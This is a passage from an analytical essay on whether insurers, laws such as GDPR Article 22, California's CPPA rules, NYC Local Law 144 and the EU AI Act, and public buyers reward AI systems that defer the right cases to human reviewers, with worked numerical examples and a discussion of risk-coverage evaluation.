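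An exclusion this broad removes the incentive to add a liability sponge, but also any insurance reward for deferring correctly. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* calls this "regulating by withdrawal" because insurers refuse to cover AI instead of setting standards that a company could meet to get coverage.

### What a discount for human review would reward

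Suppose an insurer does cover AI errors and gives a discount to companies that review 20% of their cases. Systems A and B from the earlier comparison would both qualify, although B chooses cases for review at random and leaves four times as many errors uncorrected. If the insurer pays 10 for each uncorrected error, it can expect to pay 200 per 1,000 cases for A, 800 for B, and 1,000 for a company that reviews nothing.

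If half of the companies with the discount use A and half use B, the insurer has to charge them 500 each to break even, ignoring its own expenses. Companies using A then pay 300 more than their expected claims, while companies using B pay 300 less. Companies using A that can afford to bear their own losses may then stop buying insurance. As they leave, the average claim rises and the insurer raises its price, until it charges 800 and insures only companies using B. Economists call this adverse selection. CSIS argues that insurers can't price it for AI because they can't see whether a company has the controls it claims.

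The discount would also influence what companies build. A company that reviews nothing pays a premium of 1,000. When the discounted premium is 500, the company can cut its premium by 500 by spending 200 on reviews of randomly chosen cases. Developing a system that recognises its own doubtful cases would cost more and earn no further discount. If every company chose random reviews, the discounted premium would rise to 800, and the saving of 200 would only just cover the cost of the reviews.

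Basing the discount on the share of cases reviewed would be even worse. System C would earn the largest discount because it sends every case to a person, but its reviewers correct only one error in ten, so it would still produce claims of 900.

The insurer could avoid much of this with a fairly small audit. If it checked 100 random cases from the 800 that nobody reviewed, it would expect to find two or three errors from System A and ten from System B. If it treated six or more errors as a sign of bad selection, it would misjudge each system only about one time in twenty. At the review prices in this example, the audit would cost 100, while the difference in expected claims is 600. Such an audit would be harder in fields where errors take years to come to light.

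### What happened with multi-factor authentication

Cyber insurers have already tried requiring a safeguard and relying on customers to confirm that they have it. More insurers began to require multi-factor authentication after a May 2021 hack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, a major US fuel pipeline, according to JD Supra (2022). Multi-factor authentication requires people to log in with at least two proofs of identity, such as a password and a code from their phone.

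International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, bought a cyber policy from the insurer Travelers in April 2022. The application required ICS's chief executive to sign a "Multi-Factor Authentication Attestation". Attackers hit ICS with ransomware the following month. According to Browne Jacobson, Travelers then found that ICS used multi-factor authentication for its firewall but not for its server or other systems.

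In July, Travelers asked a federal court to rescind the policy, which means cancelling it as if it had never existed. Travelers argued that it would not have issued the policy if it had known the truth, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022). The two companies agreed to the rescission in August, so no court tested the allegations. Under their agreement, the policy would not pay any past, present or future claim by anyone (Insurance Journal, 2022).

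This precedent partly supports the hope that insurers can enforce real safeguards. Riedenstein suggests in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* that insurers could promote AI safety without intending to. An insurer that refuses to cover a company without a safeguard gives the company a strong reason to install one, and the threat of rescission gives the company a reason to answer the insurer's questions honestly. But Travelers found the gap only after the attack. Forrester's *Who's Responsible For Cyber Insurance Policy Misrepresentations?* concludes that failing to validate such attestations is costly for both parties.

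Attestations about human review would be harder to enforce. An engineer can test whether a server requires a second proof of identity, but a company can truthfully attest that a person reviews every important decision even if that person corrects almost nothing. The insurer could rescind the policy if there were no reviewer, but a company with an ineffective one would keep its cover.

Insurance Thought Leadership's *'But the AI Told Me To Do It!'* proposes that companies keep a record of each important AI-assisted decision, including who requested the output, whether that person had authority, whether anyone escalated the case, and who accepted responsibility. It argues that insurers may now be charging the same price to firms with and without such records. The records would help show when nobody reviewed a decision and make it harder to invent a reviewer after a loss. But they would mainly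 show who approved the decision, which is also what an insurer needs to identify a liability sponge, a person who is there to absorb the blame. To learn whether the approval did any good, the insurer would need to compare the decisions with the right answers.

### Cover tied to measured performance

Some insurers base cover on how well the AI works. *Unveiling the Quasi-Regulatory Landscape* (Lior, Madhok and Calam, 2025) describes two examples. Munich Re, a large reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), has offered performance guarantees for AI since 2018 under the name aiSure. Armilla AI provides warranties on AI models' performance, with backing from reinsurers such as Swiss Re. Before issuing a warranty, Armilla assesses the model's training data, how the developer tested the model and how the customer will use it.

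A performance guarantee can reward correct deferral without mentioning human review. If the guarantee covers errors among the cases a system handles itself, System A does better than System B, with an error rate of 2.5% against 10%. The guarantee also needs to set a minimum share of cases that the system handles. Otherwise a vendor could keep a promised error rate below 3% by handing almost everything to the customer's staff.

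An ordinary liability insurer pays only when someone notices a mistake and makes a claim. It would pay nothing for the customers who left the hypothetical shop with wrong answers and never complained, so it has little reason to look for them. A guarantee with payments based on errors measured in a regular audit of the system's answers would count those mistakes too.

Insurance can also make a guarantee less informative. A promise to pay for every uncorrected error distinguishes System A only because it would cost System B's vendor much more. If an insurer took over the payments and charged both vendors 500, the promise would cost them the same. The guarantee remains informative only if the insurer measures each system before setting the price. An assessment like Armilla's could provide that measurement if it covers which cases the system defers, but Lior and colleagues don't mention this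 in their brief description.

### What AIUC-1 requires

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) develops AIUC-1, a private standard for certifying AI agents. In July 2026 it submitted the standard's requirements to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, with its consultation response, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The standard lists controls that a company "should" have and, for many requirements, "supplemental" controls that it "may" have.

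Several requirements in the July 2026 release concern handing cases to a person or letting one intervene.

| Requirement | What a company should have | What it may have |
|---|---|---|
| C007 (optional): flag high-risk outputs for human review | A definition of high-risk outputs and an automatic way to detect them | A process for people to review what the system flags |
| C005: prevent high-risk outputs specific to the agent | A response to detected risks, such as blocking an output or flagging it for review | Escalation procedures that define when a person must review |
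| C009 (optional): allow feedback and intervention | A way for users to pause, stop or redirect the system | Regular review of feedback and interventions |
| D003: restrict unsafe tool calls | Limits on which tools the agent can use and how often | Human approval before sensitive actions |

A company could therefore meet C007 with a system that flags risky outputs but no set process for anyone to review them. The requirement is also optional. myctrl.tools' *Flag high risk outputs*, a third-party guide to the standard, lists the typical evidence for the first control as a document or policy that defines which outputs need human review. Such a document shows that the company has a rule, but not that the system follows it well. The closest C007 comes to checking quality is a supplemental control that suggests companies regularly review how well their review process works.

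C007 also selects cases by risk alone, but correct deferral depends on how likely the system is to be right as well. A filter that flags every answer about medication would find cases where mistakes are serious, but it would send the reviewer the system's most reliable answers along with its guesses. Another requirement, D001, partly addresses the likelihood of error. It is meant to prevent hallucinations, and one of its examples is flagging uncertain or low-confidence responses.

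AIUC-1 has six requirements for outside testing of behaviour at least every three months. They cover adversarial attacks, harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs, risks defined by the customer, hallucinations and tool calls. None explicitly covers whether the agent escalates the right cases. The tool-call test could catch an agent that makes decisions beyond its intended scope when it should have asked a person. A company could also define failure to escalate as one of its own risks, and the testers would then have to look for it.

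AIUC recognizes that escalation can fail. In the same submission, it lists "inadequate escalation" among the types of failure banks should record when they report AI incidents. It could test for this by giving an agent a mix of cases it should handle and cases it should hand over, and counting how often it gets each kind wrong.

### When the insurer is also the evaluator

Auditors accredited by AIUC check a company's controls, while AIUC runs the recurring technical evaluations itself and issues the certificate. AIUC discloses a commercial interest in third-party assurance. It also warns that relying on a few evaluators or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence", and that certificates should never replace an institution's own judgement.

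An evaluator that also sells insurance isn't independent, but it has more reason than an ordinary auditor to reject a bad system, because it pays the resulting claims while the auditor keeps its fee. That incentive weakens if the evaluator passes most of the risk to a reinsurer. The evaluator also earns a premium only if the customer passes, and after a loss it has a reason to argue that the guarantee doesn't cover the failure. A buyer could reasonably accept tests run by the insurer, but should ask to see the results and have someone else settle disputes over what counts as an error.

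### Whether current tests are good enough

Even an honest insurer needs tests that predict losses. In June 2026 the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re argued that current evaluations of AI models are not fit for underwriting. Its report found that standard benchmarks are "not designed to predict real-world loss", according to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026).

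Gallagher Re gave five reasons. Benchmarks measure performance rather than behaviour, so a model with a high score can still hallucinate or make inconsistent decisions. Developers increasingly train models on benchmark material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable. Narrow tests push models to become alike. Current methods don't measure whether similar models would fail at many insured companies at once. People can give a deployed system an effectively unlimited range of inputs, and fixed safeguards can't cover them all.

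The first reason matters most for deferral, because a benchmark score doesn't show whether a model can tell which of its answers are wrong. In *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Rosanes, 2026), Ed Pocock of Gallagher Re says insurers need to know how models fail, how often, and whether the failures could be correlated. He warns that without better evaluation, the market could end up using "scale and brand as proxies for safety". The presence of a human reviewer can also serve as a proxy for safety.

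As a broker, Gallagher Re would benefit from a larger AI insurance market, so it has an interest in better tests. According to Global Reinsurance, it wants evaluators to measure hallucination rates, the consistency of decisions, how models fail and the potential for correlated failure. An insurer would learn a lot about the model from these measurements, but little about what happens after the model hands a case to a person.

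Gallagher Re does point to some progress. The research firm Artificial Analysis has an index that scores a model's hallucinations and calibration as well as its correct answers, which is closer to measuring competence awareness. Running the firm's broader Intelligence Index on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000, a small sum compared with the losses a large policy might cover. But an insurer would also need results from the customer's own cases and reviewers, since the same model can defer well at one company and badly at another. The insurer could collect these results by requiring a random audit of unreviewed cases at each policy renewal, which would also start to build the loss data that underwriters lack.

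## How laws and public buyers count human involvement

The law can also give a company a reason to add a human reviewer. Some laws apply only to decisions that a machine makes alone, so a company can avoid them by involving a person. Others require human oversight. Whether either kind encourages correct deferral depends on what the person must do to count as involved.

### Solely automated decisions in Europe

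Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them significantly. The regulation lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as one example. A company may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

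Having an employee sign every decision may not be enough for a company to avoid Article 22. According to *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum commentary from July 2026, regulators have said explicitly that a token review doesn't count. The reviewer must be able to overturn the decision and must know enough to assess the information behind it. But a reviewer could meet both conditions and still approve most of the system's mistakes.

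In *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores estimating how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked for an explanation, SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

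The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. The CJEU also worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally wouldn't have the information to explain it.

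Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the ruling extends Article 22 to service providers that generate scores, so a vendor can't always avoid the rule by pointing to its customer's staff. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the judgment applies even where bank employees took part, because they followed the score almost every time. But the judgment doesn't set a test for what a reviewer must do.

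How often people follow a score is a poor measure of how well they review it, and the same is true of how often users approve an AI agent's commands. Suppose a score gives the right answer in 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no loan decisions, and two reviewers each follow it 90% of the time. An ideal reviewer overturns exactly the 100 wrong decisions, leaving no errors. A careless reviewer overturns 100 at random, which corrects about 10 errors and creates about 90 new ones, leaving about 180 in total.

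The same problem arises with VioGén, a Spanish system that helps police assess the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, according to *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. The EDPS says such high agreement may reflect trust in the tool but raises doubts about whether the officers are using their own judgement. Settling those doubts would require knowing which recommendations were wrong.

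### California's test of human involvement

The California Privacy Protection Agency first proposed a broad rule, then narrowed it. Its *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024) covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human's decision, for example by producing a score that the reviewer uses as a primary factor, so a business could not escape the rule just by adding a reviewer who relied on the score. The final version covers only technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially replaces" it, meaning that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement.

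Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, quotes the test for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision, review and analyse the output, consider other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If the reviewer meets this test, the business does not have to warn consumers beforehand, let them opt out or give them access to information about how it used the technology. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review call this the "human involvement" exception and explain how companies can qualify for it.

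The rules are part of *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology, and Insurance Regulations*, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses that already use automated decisionmaking technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to meet these duties.

Critics thought the final test was too easy to pass. Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency Goes DOGE on Data Regulations for AI and Algorithms* warns that human control might mean one person signing off on hundreds of automated decisions a day. At 300 decisions in an eight-hour day, the reviewer would have 96 seconds for each, which might be enough for a simple application but not a complicated one.

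In *FSOR Appendix B*, the CPPA responds to commenters who wanted the regulation to mention automation bias and to guarantee reviewers enough time and resources. It says that analysing an output already includes devoting the necessary time and resources to it. On that reading, the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on each claim would be hard to defend. The CPPA also rejected other commenters' proposal that reviewers analyse outputs only "when appropriate" instead of reviewing each result.

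The California Privacy Protection Agency's test for human involvement covers reviewers' knowledge, effort and authority. A business can pass without measuring how well its reviewers perform, and a reviewer who has all three may still correct few errors. The agency nevertheless calls the test "a clear performance-based standard" and says that businesses can't avoid it by certifying themselves.

### New York City's hiring law

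New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks people for hiring and promotion. Employers that use such a tool must publish a yearly audit of its results by sex, race and ethnicity, and must tell candidates they use it. The law applies only if the tool "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion, which the city's rules define as relying solely on the tool's output, weighing it more heavily than any other criterion, or using it to overrule conclusions reached another way.

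The law sets no standard for the human involved. If an employer gives a software score 34% of the weight in its decision and gives an interview and a work sample 33% each, the law applies. If the employer then moves one percentage point from the score to the interview, the law no longer applies because the interview weighs most, although almost every candidate would get the same result. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, says employers can properly regard themselves as outside the law as long as human managers play the predominant role.

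Few employers published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 reports and 13 notices. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every public audit report they could find by November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies.

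These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no published audit may not use such a tool, may have decided that its managers' judgment counts for more than the software's output, or may be hiding an unfavourable audit. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this uncertainty. Two employers could use the same model and have different legal duties, depending on how each describes its procedures. Commenters told the CPPA that businesses had used minimal human involvement to circumvent Local Law 144, but a missing audit doesn't show whether this happened.

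Some employers may also have stayed silent to protect themselves. In nearly all the audits in *Null Compliance*, the tools passed a common test for discrimination, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most-selected group's rate. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that an unfavourable audit could attract lawsuits, so lawyers might advise that breaking the law is less risky than publishing it. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or about $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination case can cost far more.

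Enforcement was also weak. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies on complaints, and testified that it had not received a significant number. But when the state comptroller's auditors called the city's hotline about these tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

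### Why exemptions can favour reviewing everything

A system that defers correctly handles most cases alone, so a law about solely automated decisions will cover most of its work. System A in the earlier comparison decided 800 of 1,000 cases by itself and left 20 errors uncorrected. System C sent all 1,000 to a reviewer who corrected one error in ten, leaving 90. If that reviewer has the required knowledge and authority and looks at each case, System C's owner may avoid all of California's duties. System A's owner must meet them for 800 decisions, although its customers suffer fewer errors.

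Errors may not discourage a company from choosing System C, because in lending and hiring much of the harm from a wrong refusal falls on the applicant. A company that ignores this harm would compare only the cost of review with the cost of complying with the law. In the earlier example, reviewing everything cost 1,000 and System A's reviews cost 200, so full review is cheaper if compliance would cost the company more than 800. If the company trains its reviewers to spend a tenth as long on each case, full review costs 100, which is less than careful review of System A's 200 cases.

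These laws have aims besides accuracy, and a company they cover can usually keep automating. The duties to notify people and hear their objections can also catch errors the system missed. Because the affected person sends the case to a reviewer, these duties help people who suspect a mistake and are willing to complain, but not those who accept a wrong answer, like the silent customers at the hypothetical shop.

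Social media platforms in the EU may similarly remove a post automatically, but they must involve qualified staff if the user complains. Schwemer and Koivisto describe this rule in *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) and question whether a later review can undo the harm from a mistaken removal.

### Required oversight under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many AI tools for hiring and credit. Adding a person to the process doesn't exempt such a system. The duty falls first on the provider, the company that develops the system, which must design it so people can oversee it effectively.

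The provider must enable the people overseeing the system to understand its capacities and limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, defined in the article as "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two such people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

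Knowing about automation bias may do little to prevent it. Dissanayake and colleagues studied programmers who knew how limited the automatic checks were but still missed most of the silent defects. Schwemer and Koivisto complain that Article 14 presumes "almost superhuman capacities", because it expects people to monitor, detect, interpret and intervene in systems they may not fully understand.

Article 14 also doesn't specify which cases should reach a person. A vendor could provide a stop button, an override function and a manual describing the system's limits without building a system that flags doubtful cases. Flagging them would make the overseer's job much easier, but the article doesn't explicitly require it.

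The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

### What public buyers require

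Governments also buy AI, and their contracts can include requirements that the law doesn't impose. In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for federal agencies, issued two memoranda on AI. The first, M-25-21, sets rules for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. A system can count as high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so an agency can't avoid the rules just by adding a reviewer.

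M-25-21 requires agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, monitor it afterwards, train and assess the people who operate it, and provide suitable human oversight and a way to appeal. The companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, directs agencies to include contract terms that let them keep testing and monitoring what they buy. Agencies could use the two memoranda together to justify asking vendors for evidence about deferral, but neither requires a vendor to show that its system defers the right cases to humans.

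The EU's model contractual clauses for AI are voluntary terms that public bodies can copy into their contracts. The version for high-risk systems closely follows Article 14 of the AI Act, including its language on automation bias. A buyer that uses the clauses can hold a supplier to those requirements before the Act's own duties apply.

The *AI Playbook for the UK Government* (2025), written for government departments, calls for "meaningful human control at the right stages". It accepts that nobody can check every chatbot answer as it appears, so it recommends thorough testing before release and regular checks of the live tool. This is closer to correct deferral than requiring a person at every step, because it lets departments use people's time where it does the most good.

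| Rule or guidance | Role of a person | Authority to change the result | Training or knowledge | Measured error-catching by reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, as regulators read it | Takes the decision outside the rule | Needed | Needed | Not required |
| California's regulations | Takes the decision outside most duties | Needed | Needed | Not required |
| Local Law 144 | Must outweigh the tool to avoid the law | No standard | No standard | Not required |
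| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Required | Required | Required | No set rate |
| M-25-21 | Required for high-impact AI | Required | Required | Tests of the AI, but no set rate for reviewers |
| EU model clauses (high-risk) | Supplier must make oversight possible | Supplier must provide the means | Supplier must support it | No set rate |
| UK AI Playbook | Recommended at suitable stages | Recommended | Recommended | Tests of the AI, but no set rate for reviewers |

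Formal authority to override an algorithm can achieve little. According to the EDPS, a public employment service in Poland used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Client advisers could override the result, so the system would have passed most tests of whether humans had authority over it. But the advisers had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

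### Green's argument that oversight rules protect flawed systems

The policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green argues that such policies can make matters worse. The argument has four steps:

1. Governments rely on human oversight to protect people from the errors and biases of algorithms.
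2. People are mostly unable to provide that protection.
3. Oversight policies therefore make flawed algorithms look acceptable without fixing them.
4. When an algorithm causes harm, agencies and vendors can avoid responsibility because a person was supposed to be in charge.

A lot of evidence supports the claim that people can't do the job. In addition to the studies of programmers and software users described earlier, the EDPS cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, radiologists at every level of experience became much less accurate. In another study, by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 recruitment and lending professionals were no more inclined to follow recommendations from a system designed to be fair than from a biased one, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead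 of fairness. An attentive reviewer can therefore still fail to correct a bias that suits the employer.

People can improve on an AI's results when they are better than it at the task or have information it lacks, as the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and the child welfare study suggest. So Green's argument is strongest against rules that assume oversight is effective everywhere.

The third step is harder to establish, because it depends on what governments would have done without the oversight. The EDPS says the providers of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, relied on doctors to catch its mistakes. Many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge it. The EDPS also warns that organisations may neglect testing because they expect people to catch any problems. That supports Green's account of how the false reassurance works. But an organisation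 determined to automate might have bought the same system without any reviewer, in which case even a weak reviewer would have been a small improvement.

Robodebt, an Australian scheme, sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without a proper check because managers had set volume targets. The reviewers clearly failed to protect people, though it is much less clear that the government adopted the scheme because it had reviewers.

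Green's view of blame matches the idea of a liability sponge. The EDPS uses a similar term from the researcher Madeleine Elish, "moral crumple zone", for an operator who takes the blame, protecting the technology's reputation. When a reviewer misses an error, the EDPS recommends asking why the system gave that person too many alerts or too little guidance, not just why they didn't stop the error.

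Green argues that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public should be able to review that case. This would shift the burden of proof to the organisation that wants to automate. Green doesn't conclude that governments should simply remove the people overseeing algorithms.

### Conditions for oversight that works

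The EDPS accepts much of this criticism. It agrees that people can't make up for a fundamentally flawed system, and suggests public evaluation and approval before deployment. However, it maintains that human oversight can help under the right conditions. It adopts Sterz and colleagues' four conditions, described earlier, which concern the reviewer's power, knowledge, self-control and intentions, and explains what an organisation must do to meet them.

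Reviewers need enough time, fair working conditions and no fear of punishment for overruling the system. Their training should include examples of the system failing, since seeing failures firsthand can reduce automation bias. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS recommends treating the system as if it operated autonomously. This would stop organisations from using a nominal reviewer to avoid the rules for autonomous systems, although the EDPS document is practical advice and expressly not an interpretation of the law.

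The EDPS also calls it a mistake to assume that a system will hand over unusual cases, because even a system that detects its own uncertainty may carry on unless its designers gave it a way to escalate. Its example is a welfare system that should alert a person when an applicant's income records conflict with the income they declared. Where people check only a sample of decisions, the EDPS recommends checking more of the risky and low-confidence ones. Both recommendations favor systems that can identify their own doubtful answers.

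However, an organisation could meet a long list of conditions on paper, filing training certificates, staffing plans and override instructions, without ever finding out whether its reviewers correct mistakes. The EDPS therefore recommends regular outside audits and calls for standard ways to measure how well oversight works. It also discusses Johann Laux's proposal for "institutionalised distrust", under which organisations would assume that their overseers may fail, make them legally accountable and publish the results of oversight tests.

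Airport security already tests its reviewers with a technique called Threat Image Projection, which adds realistic fake images of weapons and other threats to the X-rays of passengers' bags at unpredictable moments. Screeners must respond as they would to a real threat, and they immediately learn whether they caught it. An organisation could similarly plant known errors among the cases it sends to reviewers and count how many they correct. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands worked in much the same way.

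Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, would define oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to do so: a person can take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence, detect and correct its errors, or work with it so well that together they outperform either alone. The World Economic Forum commentary would require a "demonstrated ability to override the system" and recommends regular practice without the AI to preserve reviewers' skills.

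A regulator enforcing a duty to catch errors would also have to measure mistaken overrides. A reviewer who rejected every answer would catch every error, but if the system were right 90% of the time, they would overturn 900 correct answers in every 1,000 to stop 100 wrong ones. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, and a reviewer's score on them would not measure errors in cases that the system never deferred. A public buyer could check those cases with an acceptance test before signing the contract.

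### Whether the rules have changed what vendors build

Some evidence suggests that these laws changed what buyers do. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some New York employers avoided AI hiring tools altogether after Local Law 144 took effect, even though the city was not enforcing it. The law also created business for auditors and made information about some tools public.

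The effect of Local Law 144 on hiring software is unknown. The law imposes duties on employers, most of which lease their tools from vendors, and an employer can leave the law's scope by changing its procedures without changing the software. The counts of published audits don't show whether vendors altered their models, added approval screens or changed their deferral thresholds. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination. Fisher Phillips describes state bills that would let applicants sue vendors and developers directly, which would give those companies a stronger reason to change their products.

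The SCHUFA ruling should affect vendors more directly, because a company that sells scores may now be making the regulated decision itself. But a vendor could respond by changing its contracts or its customers' procedures instead of its model. The lawyers' advice on the human involvement exception shows that businesses know how to avoid California's duties, but not how many have added a reviewer for that reason or whether those reviewers catch errors.

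It is too early to judge the AI Act's oversight duties because they won't apply to vendors for at least another year. Researchers could use that time to record how often high-risk systems defer, which cases they defer and how many errors the reviewers correct. They could then repeat the measurements after December 2027 and compare the results with those for products sold only outside the EU. This would give a much better idea of whether Article 14 led vendors to build systems that defer correctly or just to add stop buttons.

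## How well AI systems choose which cases to defer

An AI system can offer to connect users to a person much less often while almost as many users still reach one. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) compares two versions of a live conversational assistant. In the new version, the share of replies that offered to connect the user to a human fell from 9.56% to 2.49%, and the share that transferred a user who had asked for a human fell from 5.60% to 3.08%. But the rate at which users reached a human fell only from 8.56% to 8.20%. A customer who counted only these two kinds of reply would have concluded that the assistant now defers far less.

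The paper cites the steady handoff rate as evidence that the new version doesn't hand over too few cases. That is reasonable evidence of how often the assistant hands over, but the rate could have stayed steady even if the assistant handed over the wrong cases. To check whether it chose the right ones, an evaluator has to know which of the assistant's answers were wrong, including those nobody reviewed.

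### The risk–coverage curve

A system that scores its confidence in each answer can run at any deferral threshold, so a single review rate describes only one of its possible settings. The risk–coverage curve, which *AUC-based Selective Classification* (2022) traces to El-Yaniv and Wiener's work in 2010, shows the error rate at every setting. To draw it, an evaluator sorts the cases from highest to lowest confidence and, at each point down the list, calculates the error rate among the cases so far. Every curve ends at the system's overall error rate, because at full coverage the system answers every case. If the ranking is good, the curve stays low until close to the end.

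Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which is the average of those error rates. Suppose a system gives five answers, one of them wrong. If the wrong answer has the lowest confidence, the error rates down the list are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 20%, and the average is 4%. If it has the highest confidence, they are 100%, 50%, 33%, 25% and 20%, and the average is 46%, even though the system's overall accuracy is the same. Confident mistakes raise the average most because they are not deferred at almost any threshold.

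The area under the curve gives equal weight to every level of coverage, including levels that no customer would use. For a customer who can review one case in five, the relevant point on the curve is 80% coverage.

The confidence score also has to measure confidence in the final answer. *When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) studies software that identifies molecules from laboratory measurements. The software predicts which chemical substructures a molecule contains, then picks the best match from a list of candidates. Uncertainty about the substructures was a poor guide to whether the software had picked the right molecule. Uncertainty about the candidates worked much better, and even the probability of the top candidate, which takes little computation, was a strong guide. A vendor could make the same mistake by deciding whether to trust its agent's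 answer based on a score for how well the agent understood the question.

Jürgens and colleagues also show how to turn the curve into a guarantee. They apply a procedure from Geifman and El-Yaniv that uses cases with known answers to find a threshold that keeps selective risk below a chosen limit, with a chosen probability. A buyer could write such a limit into a contract, but the guarantee holds only if future cases resemble those used to set the threshold.

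### Comparing a system with random deferral

Random deferral leaves the error rate on the remaining cases unchanged on average, so its risk–coverage curve is flat. An evaluator can use it as a baseline by working out how many errors it would have caught at the system's deferral rate.

In the earlier example, Systems A and B each got 100 of 1,000 cases wrong and deferred 200. A random 200 would include 20 errors on average, give or take about 4. System B's deferrals included 20, which shows no skill, while System A's included 80, far too many to be luck. A perfect choice would have included all 100, so System A got three quarters of the way from random to perfect.

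The comparison has to use the same deferral rate because deferring more cases catches more errors, even when the cases are chosen at random. If a system would make 100 errors in 1,000 cases, deferring half the cases at random will catch about 50 of them. A system that defers only 50 cases and catches 40 errors catches fewer in total, but deferring 50 cases at random would have caught only about 5.

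A poor rule for choosing which cases to defer can look perfect in a small sample. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), an AI agent judged 60 possible fraud cases and got 21 wrong. A rule for escalating doubtful cases sent two to a person, and the agent had been wrong on both. But two cases drawn at random would both have been errors about 12% of the time, and the rule missed the other 19 errors. The agent's accuracy on the cases it kept was 67.2%, only slightly higher than its 65.0% overall. A simple cut-off on the underlying fraud score, without the agent, was right 71.7% of the time. The researchers devised the rule after looking at the same 60 cases, and they call the result exploratory.

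### Agents that have to ask

An AI agent often needs to defer a single question during a long task instead of the whole case. Some tests of agents grade deferral incorrectly. *MM-tau-p$^2$* (2026) describes an agent that correctly traced a customer's phone problem to a locked SIM card, then transferred the customer to a human because it could not unlock the card. The grading counted this as a failure. Harder tasks need a handover more often, so such grading penalises agents most on the tasks where deferring matters most.

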